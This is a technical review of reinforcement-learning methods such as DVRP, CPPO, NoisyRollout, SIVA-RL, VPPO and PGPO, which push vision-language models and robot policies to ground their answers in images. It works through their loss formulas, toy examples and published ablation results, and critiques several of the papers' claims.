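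The two demands also seem to work better together than one after the other. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) also used handwritten digits in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. A network trained first on faint noise and then on changes of content got 52% of noisy digits and 67% of changed digits right. A network trained on both at once got 79% and 71%. An ordinary network did better on changed digits, with 80%, but got every noisy one wrong. The tests were small, with 100 digits of each kind. The researchers also found that people had to label the digits, because the program that altered them often assigned the wrong label.

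A two-sided objective therefore needs a way to tell which alterations change the answer. *Balanced Adversarial Training* used dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, and Rauter and colleagues used human labels. In robotics, *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) uses edited scenes. A robot's action should stay the same when a distracting object is removed or the table's texture changes, but it should change when the target object is moved. DVRP and CPPO have neither labels nor control over the scene, so they rely on the assumption that certain types of alteration, such as heavy masking, remove the evidence and that others, such as mild noise, leave it in place.

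### DVRP: one masked view and one noisy view

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, introduced the Differential Visual Reasoning Policy, or DVRP. Its masked view is the same as PAPO's, and its third view mixes the image with random noise:

noised image = √(1 − β) · image + √β · noise

The value of β controls the mixture and falls along an S-shaped curve during training. For mathematics problems, it starts at step 500 of a noising scale and ends near zero. The researchers don't specify how many steps the scale has, but if it has 1,000, which is common, β starts at about 0.5 and the first images are about half noise.

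The program rescores the responses under both altered views, as PAPO does under its masked one. Training maximises

J(θ) = J_GRPO(θ) + λ₁ · KL(π ‖ πₘ) − λ₂ · KL(π ‖ πₙ) − λ₃ · [H(πₘ) + H(πₙ)]

where π, πₘ and πₙ are the model's outputs with the original, masked and noised image. The plus sign makes the first divergence a reward, so this is the sensitivity term. The minus sign makes the second a penalty, so this is the invariance term. Both have a weight of 0.01. The last part penalises entropy, with a weight of 0.05. There is no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

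The entropy penalty blocks a trivial way of being stable. A model that gave every token the same probability, whatever image it received, would produce identical outputs for the original and noised views and so incur no invariance penalty. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its output would have an entropy of about 11.9 nats, so the entropy penalty would be large. But a model can also be stable by confidently repeating the language prior, and because that output has low entropy, only the sensitivity term discourages it.

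Applied to the three chair models, with the dimmed photograph standing in for the noised one, the terms come to:

| Model | Sensitivity | Invariance | Sum of the two | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | +0.0079 | −0.00002 | +0.0079 | −0.0489 | −0.0410 |
| Shortcut | +0.0001 | 0 | +0.0001 | −0.0374 | −0.0373 |
| Reacts to everything | +0.0079 | −0.0079 | 0 | −0.0611 | −0.0611 |

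The first two terms work as intended. The model that reacts to everything loses through the invariance term what it gained through the sensitivity term, so only the grounded model gains overall. The entropy penalty then gives the shortcut model a slightly higher score, because the grounded model becomes less certain when the chairs disappear. PAPO's penalty has the same flaw. A one-word answer exaggerates the flaw, since many tokens in a real response have low entropy under every view, but five times the weight on entropy is still a lot when the desired behaviour includes some uncertainty.

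Gao and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-VL models on ViRL39K, and trained separate versions on medical questions. They tested each on six general benchmarks, mostly mathematical, or four medical ones. The 7B model's scores, averaged over eight answers per question, show what each term contributes:

| Training | General | Medical | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 |
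| with sensitivity only | 64.0 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| with invariance only | 63.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| with both | 65.2 | 76.4 | 69.7 |

The sensitivity term adds 2.7 points by itself and the invariance term adds 1.6. Together they add 4.3, exactly the sum, so neither term makes the other more effective, although Gao and colleagues describe the result as synergy. The medical gains are larger, and the medical test questions come from the same four datasets as the training questions.

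The ablation does not include a run with only the entropy penalty. Such a penalty accounted for most of PAPO's apparent lead over a collapsed DAPO baseline, so it could account for some of the gain here too.

It is also unclear what the invariance term teaches. Before this training, Gao and colleagues tested the 7B model on altered images. Noise lowered its general average from 42.9 to 42.7 and its medical average from 59.5 to 59.2, while masking lowered them to 27.5 and 38.6. The model's accuracy was therefore already stable under noise. The researchers take this as a sign that the invariance term is safe to add, but it also means that the term had little instability to correct. The term may limit changes that the rest of the training would otherwise cause, or individual answers may have varied more than the averages did. Measuring the divergence under noise before and after training would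 help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation reports only accuracy.

### Why medical images need milder alterations

For medical questions, Gao and colleagues mask 20% of the image instead of 60% and start the noise at step 100 instead of 500. A diagnosis may depend on a small lesion or the edge of an organ, which heavy masking easily hides. Strong noise can also hide such details or look like a scanner fault. Diagrams and everyday photographs contain more repetition, so a model can often work out a missing part from what remains.

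The medical results support the milder settings. With the sensitivity term alone, the average score is 74.3 at 20% masking, 73.1 at 40% and 71.4 at 60%. With the invariance term alone, it is 73.0 when the noise starts at step 100, 71.8 at step 300 and 70.1 at step 500, the last of which is slightly below plain GRPO's 70.4. Noise strong enough to hide a lesion is no longer harmless, and the invariance term then penalises the model for responding to the lesion's disappearance. Tramèr and colleagues described this problem.

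The evidence that mathematics needs strong alterations is much weaker. An appendix table gives general averages of 63.3, 64.3 and 65.2 for the three masked shares, and 63.6, 64.6 and 65.2 for the three noise levels. But the top scores in both series exactly match the full method's results on every benchmark. The main ablation, apparently with the same settings, gives 64.0 for the sensitivity term alone and 63.0 for the invariance term alone. Substituting those figures would make 40% the best masked share and step 500 the worst starting point tested. The researchers probably copied the full method's scores into the wrong rows, or left both terms switched on in those runs.

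On medical questions, noise added by the formula above gives 73.0, and plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 71.2. According to the formula, both are Gaussian, although Gao and colleagues describe their noise as more structured. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the amount of noise or from how the formula scales the image.

### CPPO: a reward that levels off

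DVRP keeps PAPO's unbounded sensitivity term. Contrastive Perception Policy Optimization, or CPPO, combines both demands in a single loss that stops paying once the outputs differ enough. A training step for the chairs runs as follows:

1. The model writes five responses to the original photograph, and GRPO computes their advantages as usual.
2. The program makes an evidence-removing view, either by blacking out 80% of the patches or by cropping the photograph to 30% of its area.
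3. It computes how much the entropy of each token rises when this view replaces the original, and keeps the half of the tokens with the largest rises.
4. It makes an evidence-preserving view by changing the colours, blurring the photograph slightly, tilting the perspective or rotating it by up to 10 degrees.
5. For the selected tokens in responses with a positive advantage, it computes a contrastive loss and subtracts it from the GRPO objective with a weight of 0.02.

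The loss is InfoNCE, which researchers developed to teach networks which pairs of inputs belong together. Let D₊ be the KL divergence between the model's output for the original and for the evidence-preserving view, and D₋ the divergence for the evidence-removing view. Then

L = −ln[ exp(−D₊/τ) / ( exp(−D₊/τ) + exp(−D₋/τ) ) ] = ln[ 1 + exp( −(D₋ − D₊)/τ ) ]

The second form shows that the loss depends only on the gap D₋ − D₊. The temperature τ sets the scale on which the loss measures that gap.

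If mild noise changes the grounded model's probability for "four" from 0.9 to 0.88, then D₊ is 0.002, D₋ is 0.79, and at a temperature of 1 the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.79) ≈ 0.37. For the shortcut model, both divergences are close to zero, and the loss is about 0.69. The model that reacts to everything also has a loss of 0.69, since its two divergences are equal and cancel. So does a model that gives every token the same probability. Since that model does no better than the shortcut model, CPPO does not need DVRP's entropy penalty.

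Differentiating the loss shows how strongly it pushes the gap to widen. The pressure is (1/τ) / (1 + exp((D₋ − D₊)/τ)):

| Gap in nats | Loss, τ = 1 | Pressure, τ = 1 | Pressure, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (shortcut model) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.79 (grounded model) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | almost 0 |

PAPO and DVRP give the same reward for each additional nat of divergence from the masked output. Under CPPO, the pressure to diverge weakens as the outputs separate, and the loss can never fall below zero. At the temperature CPPO uses, 0.1, the pressure weakens abruptly. The loss therefore pushes the shortcut model strongly but has little effect on the grounded model, whose outputs already differ enough.

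This should make a large weight less harmful, and it seems to. After training on 2,100 geometry problems, the 3B model averaged 37.5, 38.6, 37.0 and 35.2 across four benchmarks with weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 34.7 for GRPO. Doubling the best weight removes most of the gain, but the model doesn't collapse as it did with PAPO at 0.04. The comparison with PAPO is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different training data and a weight of 0.04 on one loss isn't equivalent to 0.04 on the other.

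### Where CPPO applies the loss

Because CPPO is restricted to responses with a positive advantage, it doesn't reward a wrong answer for depending on the image, as PAPO does. But the restriction also means that CPPO has no effect when all five responses are correct, which happens 59% of the time for a shortcut model that answers "four" with probability 0.9. CPPO therefore can't correct a model that is always right for the wrong reason, even though such a model is an obvious target for this kind of training.

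The selection of tokens involves a similar compromise. Solving an equation doesn't require the image once the model has read the numbers, so requiring every step to depend on the image makes little sense. Entropy offers a way to find the tokens that do depend on it, and takes little compute to calculate. Masking the chairs raises the entropy of "four" by 0.29 nats for the grounded model and by 0.10 for the shortcut model. A token that should depend on the image but doesn't will therefore rank low, and the loss may miss it. The loss also misses a model that switches from a confident "four" to a confident "two" when it sees black patches, because the entropy falls. The researchers compared their selection with passages that another language model, GPT-5 mini, had marked as describing the image. The selection matched those passages much better than a random choice of tokens did, though the researchers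 acknowledge that GPT-5 mini's markings are imperfect.

These restrictions account for most of CPPO's gain:

| Training, 3B model on geometry problems | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7 |
| with the loss on all tokens | 35.0 |
| with the loss on half of the tokens | 36.6 |
| and only in responses with a positive advantage | 38.6 |

The contrastive loss adds only 0.3 points over GRPO when it is applied to all tokens in all responses. Applying it only to selected tokens adds another 1.6 points, and selecting responses as well adds 2.0 more. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore comes from selecting where to apply the loss.

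The average also depended on the share of tokens selected. With both restrictions in place, it was 37.0 at a quarter of the tokens, 38.6 at half and 36.6 at three-quarters. At 5%, it was 31.6, lower than without the loss. An inconsistency in the published method may explain the low average at 5%. One formula divides the summed loss by the length of the response, while the algorithm divides it by the number of selected tokens. If the program follows the algorithm, each token selected at 5% carries ten times the weight of one selected at 50%, and the model's response may depend on a few words. Anyone who reimplements CPPO needs to settle which divisor to use first, because at the standard setting the choice changes the effective weight by a factor of two.

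### Do the alterations do what they should?

Both methods assume that one type of alteration removes the evidence and another preserves it. The researchers behind *CPPO* tested this by giving altered images to the 7B model before training:

| Images | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| original | 42.1 |
| changed colours | 41.3 |
| slight blur | 41.4 |
| changed perspective | 41.2 |
| rotation | 40.7 |
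| 80% of patches masked | 26.3 |
| cropped to 30% | 27.3 |

On average, the two groups behave as intended. The harmless alterations cost at most 1.4 points, and the harmful ones cost about 15.

Averages can hide exceptions for both masking and colour changes. The model keeps over 60% of its original accuracy after masking, so on many questions the remaining patches still contain the evidence or the model doesn't need it. Tang and colleagues start from this ambiguity in SIVA-RL, and use the observed drop in reward to decide which term to apply. The colour changes can reduce an image to a fifth of its original saturation. A sample question in *CPPO* asks how many objects remain after taking away the brown cubes and the grey cylinders, and at that saturation a brown cube could easily pass for grey. For that question, the alteration removes the evidence, but the loss still trains the model to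 keep its output the same. No fixed list of alterations avoids this problem because, as Tramèr and colleagues argued about distances, whether a change is harmless depends on the question.

Combining different kinds of alteration helps somewhat. For the harmless alteration, changing only colour gave an average of 37.0, changing only geometry gave 37.8, and changing both gave 38.6. For the harmful alteration, masking alone gave 38.1, cropping alone gave 38.5, and using both gave 38.6. A cropped photograph contains no black patches, so a model trained with cropping can't increase its loss gap just by detecting them. Cropping alone works as well as masking, which suggests that the accuracy gain doesn't come from patch detection.

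### More computation or a better signal?

CPPO runs the model on two extra views of each image, which makes training take 39% longer. The simplest explanation for a higher score would be that extra computation. The researchers therefore trained the 3B model on ViRL39K with GRPO for four passes through the data instead of two:

| Training | Added time | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two passes | none | 38.7 |
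| GRPO, four passes | 100% | 39.5 |
| CPPO, two passes | 39% | 40.5 |

CPPO leads GRPO by 1.8 points, and doubling GRPO's training reduces that lead to 1 point. This control, which few papers on these methods include, makes the remaining lead better evidence for the contrastive signal than a comparison with equal passes would be. However, the result comes from a single run of each kind. The researchers report p-values of 0.02 or less in a separate experiment on the geometry problems, but the variation they plot is between eight sampled responses, and another training run could differ by more.

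CPPO raised the 3B model's average across all seven benchmarks from 37.8 to 40.0. The relative improvement over GRPO was smaller for the 7B model, at 3.7% compared with 6.0% for the 3B model. Neither the CPPO experiments nor those of Gao and colleagues used models larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Distorting the image only while the model writes

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gets some of the same benefit with a much simpler method that leaves the GRPO objective unchanged. The model writes six responses to the original image and six to a copy with added noise. GRPO pools all twelve to compute the advantages, and the update then treats every response as an answer to the original image.

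Suppose all six responses to the clear photograph say "four", while three of the six to the noisy one say "three". With plain GRPO, the model would learn nothing from the first six. In the pooled group, the nine correct responses each have an advantage of +0.58 and the three wrong ones −1.73. The update makes "three", a plausible misreading that appeared under noise, less likely when the model sees the clear photograph. The total number of responses stays at twelve, so the method takes no additional time.

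Trained with NoisyRollout on 2,100 geometry problems, the 7B model averaged 59.2 on five other benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for GRPO. Greater variety among responses doesn't fully explain this, because sampling GRPO's responses more randomly brought a much smaller gain. For a 32B model, larger than any in the DVRP and CPPO experiments, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points. On HallusionBench, a test of perception, the 7B model scored 72.1 with NoisyRollout and 69.8 with GRPO. The untrained model scores 71.2 if it answers directly, without writing out its reasoning. Much of NoisyRollout's gain therefore makes up for a loss that the reasoning format caused.

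NoisyRollout also fails when the noise is too strong. As the starting noise increased from step 0 to 500, accuracy on the training task's own test set rose from 51.4 to 54.9. At 550 it dropped to 39.6, and at 600 the run diverged. Responses to an unrecognisable image are nearly always wrong, and the model would rarely produce them if given the clear image. They are therefore poorly suited to an update that assumes the model produced them from the clear image. For this reason, Liu and colleagues reduce the noise during training. When they kept it constant, accuracy on the geometry test ended at 43.9.

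Other groups found mixed results. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, NoisyRollout raised the 3B model's average from 58.2 to 61.4, but the 7B model scored 65.1, slightly below GRPO. In *CPPO*, a 7B NoisyRollout model averaged 47.7 on seven benchmarks, only slightly below CPPO's 48.2, even though CPPO needs two extra views and a new loss.

NoisyRollout does not specifically discourage shortcuts. A model that relies on a shortcut would answer "four" as often with the noisy photograph as with the clear one, and each of those answers would earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues instead made guessing harder by removing the answer options from their multiple-choice training questions.

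## Choosing the examples and words to which the terms apply

PAPO, DVRP and CPPO specify in advance whether each type of alteration should change the model's output, but a random mask may cover the chairs in one photograph and only bare wall in another. The words of a response also differ in how much they depend on the image. In "I can see four chairs, so the answer is 4", PAPO applies its sensitivity term to both "four", which depends on the photograph, and the final "4", which follows from the preceding text.

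Several newer methods choose their targets more carefully. SIVA-RL chooses between examples, and two other methods, VPPO and PGPO, choose between words.

### How much the effect of an alteration varies

Tang and colleagues tested three ways of altering images before they designed SIVA-RL. They drew 200 questions from each of nine benchmarks, 1,800 in all, and kept the 906 that the model answered correctly with the original image. Then they compared those answers with the answers it gave when shown a black image, a randomly masked image, or an image altered by PatchSwap, which pastes pieces of the image over other pieces.

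| Alteration | Answer became wrong | Answer stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| black image | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| random mask | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| PatchSwap | 61.8% | 38.2% |

If the model samples its answers, it would also have failed a few of these questions on a second try with the original image. Even so, a rule that assumes masking always removes the evidence would be wrong for a large share of these questions.

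The first row also affects how we should read the other two. With a black image, the model could answer only by guessing or from the wording, and it got about 290 of the 906 questions right. Most of those answers would probably stay correct under milder alterations too. If they all do, they make up more than four-fifths of the answers that stayed correct under the mask and under PatchSwap. A stable answer would then usually mean that the model didn't need the image, and only occasionally that the alteration missed the evidence. That would be a problem for SIVA-RL, which uses stable answers as examples of desirable stability.

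### Turning a drop in accuracy into a weight

SIVA-RL leaves the ordinary GRPO or DAPO update in place and adds two terms. For each question, a training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes five responses to the original image, and the algorithm computes their advantages as usual.
2. The program divides the image into cells 28 pixels square and marks 60% of them as candidates. It overwrites each candidate with a probability of 0.75, so about 45% of the image changes. The new content comes from an unmarked cell elsewhere in the same image, at least a quarter of the maximum distance away.
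3. A frozen copy of the current model answers the question four times with each version of the image. The difference in average score is the drop, Δ.
4. A formula converts the drop into a sensitivity weight and an invariance weight.
5. The model rescores the five responses from step 1 under the altered image, which gives an estimated divergence D per token.
6. The sensitivity loss is max(0, 0.05 − D), and the invariance loss is max(0, D − 0.01). The program averages each loss over the batch using the weights from step 4, then adds them to the objective with coefficients of 0.005 and 0.001.

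PatchSwap leaves no black patches for the model to detect, although the edges of the pasted squares may still be visible. It can also appear to add objects. For example, part of a chair pasted onto a wall may look like an extra chair. In one failure case from Tang and colleagues, the trained model counted nine objects in a picture that contained eight, then counted fifteen after PatchSwap.

The weights in step 4 are

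w_sens = b · clip( (Δ − 0.05) / 0.45, 0, 1 )

w_inv = b · [ 1 − clip( Δ / 0.05, 0, 1 ) ]

where clip sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The gate b is 1 if the model scores at least 0.75 on the original image and gives a readable answer under both versions. Otherwise b is 0 and the question gets neither term.

Suppose the frozen copy says "four" in all four answers to the original photograph and in three of the four answers to the altered one. The drop is 0.25, the sensitivity weight is (0.25 − 0.05)/0.45 ≈ 0.44, and the invariance weight is 0. Other results work out like this:

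| Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop | Sensitivity weight | Invariance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The design allows a gap between the drops that earn an invariance weight and the larger drops that earn a sensitivity weight. Questions whose drop fell in that gap would get no extra training. In the published runs the two ranges meet at 0.05, so there is no gap. Even a small gap there would contain no questions, because with four answers scored 0 or 1 the smallest positive drop is 0.25. In practice, the gate excludes nearly all the questions that get no extra training.

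The margins address the weakness that made PAPO collapse. Once the divergence passes 0.05, the sensitivity loss is zero, so increasing the divergence further does not reduce the loss. The grounded chair model's divergence is 0.79, far above that threshold.

The shortcut model fares worse. Suppose PatchSwap has the same effect on the two chair models as masking the chairs, lowering the probability of answering "four" from 0.9 to 0.3 for the grounded model and from 0.9 to 0.85 for the shortcut model. With four answers per image, the grounded model gets a sensitivity weight in about 92% of audits, though it has nothing left to correct. The shortcut model gets an invariance weight in about 60% of audits and a sensitivity weight in only 35%, when it does worse on the altered image by chance. More answers per audit wouldn't help, because its true drop of 0.05 qualifies for neither weight. The invariance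 loss does little harm at first, since the shortcut model's divergence is already close to the margin of 0.01, but it penalizes any later increase.

Tang and colleagues use the drop to assign weights and do not treat it as proof of grounding. Their schedule also offsets the problem, because the first 200 of 300 training steps are a warm-up that applies a PAPO-style sensitivity term to every altered image. Routing by outcome begins only after that.

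### What the routing adds

SIVA-RL improved all four combinations of model and algorithm that Tang and colleagues tried, averaged over nine benchmarks:

| Model and algorithm | Baseline | SIVA-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 53.89 | 5.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 62.90 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.40 | 55.98 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.25 | 8.24 |

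The last gain is misleading, because the baseline score is the same as that of the collapsed DAPO run in the PAPO experiments, where PAPO reached 63.16. The 3B result with GRPO is more informative, and it comes with an ablation:

| Training, 3B model with GRPO | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.92 |
| with PatchSwap, no routing | 50.36 |
| with all-or-nothing sensitivity weights | 51.40 |
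| with graded sensitivity weights instead | 51.82 |
| and the warm-up | 52.64 |
| and the invariance term | 53.89 |

PatchSwap alone accounts for 2.4 of the 6 points. Graded routing adds 1.5, the warm-up 0.8 and the invariance term 1.3. The gain from the invariance term is somewhat surprising, since many stable answers probably come from questions that don't need the image. The term may make the model react less to pasted patches in general, which would help even on those questions.

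Small differences in this table may be noise. When the researchers varied the share of candidate cells, the average was 53.89 at 60%, 51.92 at 80% and 53.23 at 100%. A smooth effect of masking is unlikely to produce that dip, so separate runs may well differ by a point or more. Much of the default setting's lead also comes from MMK12, the benchmark used for validation during training, where it scored 64.63 and the other settings scored between 59.55 and 61.52.

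The benefit of routing also depends on the alteration. With random masks, the complete method raised the average from 49.92 to 51.12, a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 3.5 for PatchSwap. The outcome audit therefore does not fully make up for a less effective alteration. It also requires eight more answers per question on top of the five that GRPO needs. A GRPO run with the same total computation would show how much of the gain the extra computation could produce without routing.

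During the routing stage, the divergence on sensitivity-weighted examples stayed between about 0.05 and 0.15 for most of training, and on invariance-weighted examples it settled between about 0.02 and 0.06. Tang and colleagues take this separation as a sign that both terms are working. But some separation would appear without any training, because examples with a large drop in accuracy tend to start with a larger divergence.

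### Giving the reward to the words that need the image

In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) blackened each image patch with a probability of 0.5 and measured, for each response token, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original and masked images. On mathematics problems whose diagrams carry essential information, most tokens had a divergence near zero, and the number of tokens fell exponentially as the divergence rose. The tokens with high divergence were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators.

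Their method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization or VPPO, contains no sensitivity term. It uses the divergence to decide where the ordinary reward for a correct answer applies:

- In each response, only the 40% of tokens with the highest divergence take part in the update.
- The algorithm multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that rises with its average divergence. The factor is 0.9 for the least dependent response in the batch and has an upper limit that varies from batch to batch.

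In the group of ten responses to the chairs question, nine are right and one is wrong. If the factor ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, a right answer that depends heavily on the photograph gets an advantage of +0.37, and a lucky guess gets +0.30. But the factor also scales penalties, so a wrong answer that came from misreading the photograph is penalized more (−3.3) than a wrong guess (−2.7).

The ablations for the 7B model separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of using fewer of them:

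| Tokens in the update | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| all (DAPO) | 55.0 |
| random 40% | 54.8 |
| 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| 40% with the highest KL divergence | 57.1 |
| the same, with weighted responses | 57.5 |

Huang and colleagues explain VPPO's success partly through a theorem that, under simplifying assumptions, using 40% of the tokens reduces the variance of the update to roughly 40% of its original value. That argument applies equally to a random 40% of the tokens, but the random selection brought no improvement, so the gain must come mostly from which tokens are kept.

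This comparison is also fairer than some in the PAPO experiments. Both VPPO and its DAPO baseline had an entropy penalty. Without it, the baseline scored only 49.0. VPPO takes about 10% longer to train, but DAPO still averaged 55.0 when it had the same time. With a 32B model, VPPO scored 64.6 and DAPO 63.5, so some benefit remains at a larger scale, though less than half as much.

VPPO drops 60% of the tokens entirely. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, give every token a weight instead. Their method is Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization, or PGPO. It computes the model's predictions without the image by blocking attention to it, which leaves the positions of the words unchanged. Then it takes each token's KL divergence S, compresses it to ln(1 + S), and rescales the results within the response so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled value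 I sets the weight:

- below 0.4, the weight is I / 0.4;
- from 0.4 upwards, the weight is 1 + 2 · (I − 0.4) / 0.6.

Finally, PGPO rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response, and multiplies the advantage by them. For a response of five tokens:

| Rescaled dependence I | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before the last step | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Final weight | 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.31 |

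The last step keeps the total advantage of each response the same. Without it, boosting some responses more than others would disturb the balance between positive and negative advantages in the group. This step also allows weights to exceed 3. In a response of 100 tokens, if ten have a dependence of 1 and the others 0.04, each of the ten gets a weight of 7.7.

Ye and colleagues reran the competing methods themselves, on seven benchmarks and a vision-centred subset of one of them:

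| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 43.84 | 52.69 |
| PAPO | 45.19 | 53.58 |
| VPPO | 45.31 | 54.08 |
| PGPO | 46.00 | 54.70 |

PGPO leads DAPO by about two points at both sizes. The 7B DAPO score was taken at its best point before the run collapsed, so the collapse does not explain the gap. PGPO's lead over VPPO is only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Reducing the weight of independent tokens helps more than boosting dependent ones. On MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, the 3B model scored 58.76 with DAPO, 60.34 with the reduction alone, 59.04 with the boost alone and 62.06 with both. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cut that last score to 56.11, below DAPO's.

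Because PGPO rescales dependence within each response, some token always gets the highest weight, even if nothing in the response depends much on the image. The shortcut model's correct "four" could therefore receive a large boost. VPPO's token filter has the same property, but VPPO also gives more weight to responses that depend more on the image. Neither method directly rewards a token for becoming more dependent on the image. Still, Ye and colleagues found that average dependence rose steadily during PGPO training but levelled off late in DAPO training.

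### KL divergence or a rise in entropy?

VPPO and PGPO measure a token's dependence on the image by KL divergence. CPPO selects tokens by how much removing the evidence from the image raises their entropy. The two measures can give completely different results for the same word.

Suppose a photograph shows three chairs, but the wording leads the model to expect four. With the photograph, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.95 and "four" 0.05. Without it, these probabilities are reversed. The model is equally certain both times, so removing the photograph leaves the entropy at 0.20 nats, while the KL divergence between the two distributions is 2.65 nats. Ye and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for KL divergence. An image that overrules a confident expectation is the best evidence that a model is using the image, and a method based on entropy would miss it.

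The argument for entropy in *CPPO* rests on mutual information, the average amount that the image tells us about the next token. That argument is sound for averages. Imagine that 95% of photographs show four chairs and 5% show three, and that the model counts perfectly when it sees them. Without a photograph, it gives "four" a probability of 0.95 and "three" 0.05. Then:

| Photograph | Share of cases | KL divergence | Rise in entropy |
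|---|---|---|---|
| four chairs | 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| three chairs | 5% | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| average | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The averages are identical, as the theory requires, but KL divergence puts most of the information in the unusual photographs, where the image changes the answer, while entropy spreads it evenly. KL divergence therefore seems better for choosing individual tokens.

Ye and colleagues also object that entropy can fall when the image is removed, which would give a token negative dependence. Negative values would be a serious problem for PGPO, which multiplies advantages by its weights, but they matter less for CPPO, which ranks tokens and keeps only those whose entropy rises.

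The advantage of KL divergence is smaller in practice than in theory, because PGPO doesn't compute it over the whole vocabulary. To save memory, it uses Schulman's estimate, which needs only the probabilities of the word that the model wrote. For the grounded chair model, the estimate for "four" is 0.43. For a model that gives "four" a probability of 0.3 with the photograph and 0.9 without it, the estimate is 0.90. The estimate therefore ranks a word that the image made less likely above one that the image supported. CPPO, however, computes entropy over the whole vocabulary.

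VPPO apparently uses the same estimate. In one ablation, Huang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the drop in the written word's probability, and the average fell from 57.5 to 50.3, well below DAPO. They explain that a measure based on one word misses changes elsewhere in the distribution, but this can't be the reason if their KL estimate also uses only that word. A likelier explanation is that the two formulas rank words differently. If a word's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the drop is only 0.019, but the estimated divergence is 2.05, more than four times the value for the grounded model's "four". Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence, did almost as well as KL, with 56.9.

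No published experiment compares KL divergence with a rise in entropy inside the same method. The entropy row in VPPO's table uses a ranking of tokens by their entropy with the original image, which measures uncertainty rather than dependence. A model that reads the number 25 off a diagram may be quite sure of it, and a ranking by plain entropy would discard the number. The missing experiment would take little extra compute, because the two passes that VPPO already makes through the model could supply both measures.

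### Shuffled frames and uninformative cameras

In video, the evidence may lie in the order of events. T-GRPO, a variant of GRPO from the Video-R1 project, has the model answer the same question with the frames in order and with the frames shuffled. If the ordered video yields a larger share of correct answers, the correct responses to it receive a bonus. For example, shuffling a clip of a man and a cup removes the order needed to tell whether he picks the cup up or puts it down. If six of eight answers are correct with the ordered frames and four of eight with the shuffled ones, those six receive the bonus. Shuffling should not affect answers about the cup's colour.

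Like SIVA-RL, T-GRPO relies on the observed effect of an alteration. It doesn't use a divergence, so the model can't raise its reward by writing unpredictable text. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if correctness were the only reward, raising the reward for every correct response from 1 to 1.3 would not change the advantages. The bonus can affect the update only if the reward includes something else, such as points for following a format. In that case, the bonus gives correctness more weight.

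In robotics, researchers can choose targets without relying on the model's answers. Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, studied policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A robot driving across a room needs its head camera, while its wrist cameras show only the floor. Yet an unfamiliar object in a wrist camera's view could stall the robot, apparently because the policy had learned to associate the floor's appearance with being on the right path.

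Their method, evidence-gated regularisation, scores each camera by how much of its view the relevant objects fill, relative to the best camera at that moment. Call the score E. Two weights follow from it:

w_inv = max( 0, (0.2 − E) / 0.2 )

w_suff = max( 0, (E − 0.5) / 0.5 )

Suppose the robot must pick up a can that fills 8% of the head camera's view, 2.8% of the right wrist camera's and 0.4% of the left one's. These shares give scores of 1, 0.35 and 0.05. The left camera gets an invariance weight of 0.75, so training penalises the policy if its action changes when random rectangles of noise cover parts of that view. The head camera gets a sufficiency weight of 1, so training penalises the policy if its action changes when only the head camera's view is left intact. The right camera's score falls between the thresholds, so it gets neither term. For touch sensors, the score depends on contact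 or on similarity to a known pattern. If no camera shows the relevant objects, the method switches off both terms.

Both terms reward only stability in the output. Only the main training loss keeps the policy from ignoring its sensors, by training it to imitate demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on four tasks, with 40 trials per condition:

| Condition | Successes, original policy | Successes, with the method |
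|---|---|---|
| all sensors intact | 28 | 32 |
| uninformative sensor corrupted | 21 | 36 |
| only one informative sensor intact | 10 | 29 |
| unfamiliar object in view | 12 | 34 |

The first difference could easily be chance, but the other three are far too large to be chance. On a second robot with touch sensors, successes with only one useful sensor intact rose from 8 to 18 out of 20. With an unfamiliar object in view, successes rose from 11 to 14, but this increase is not statistically significant.

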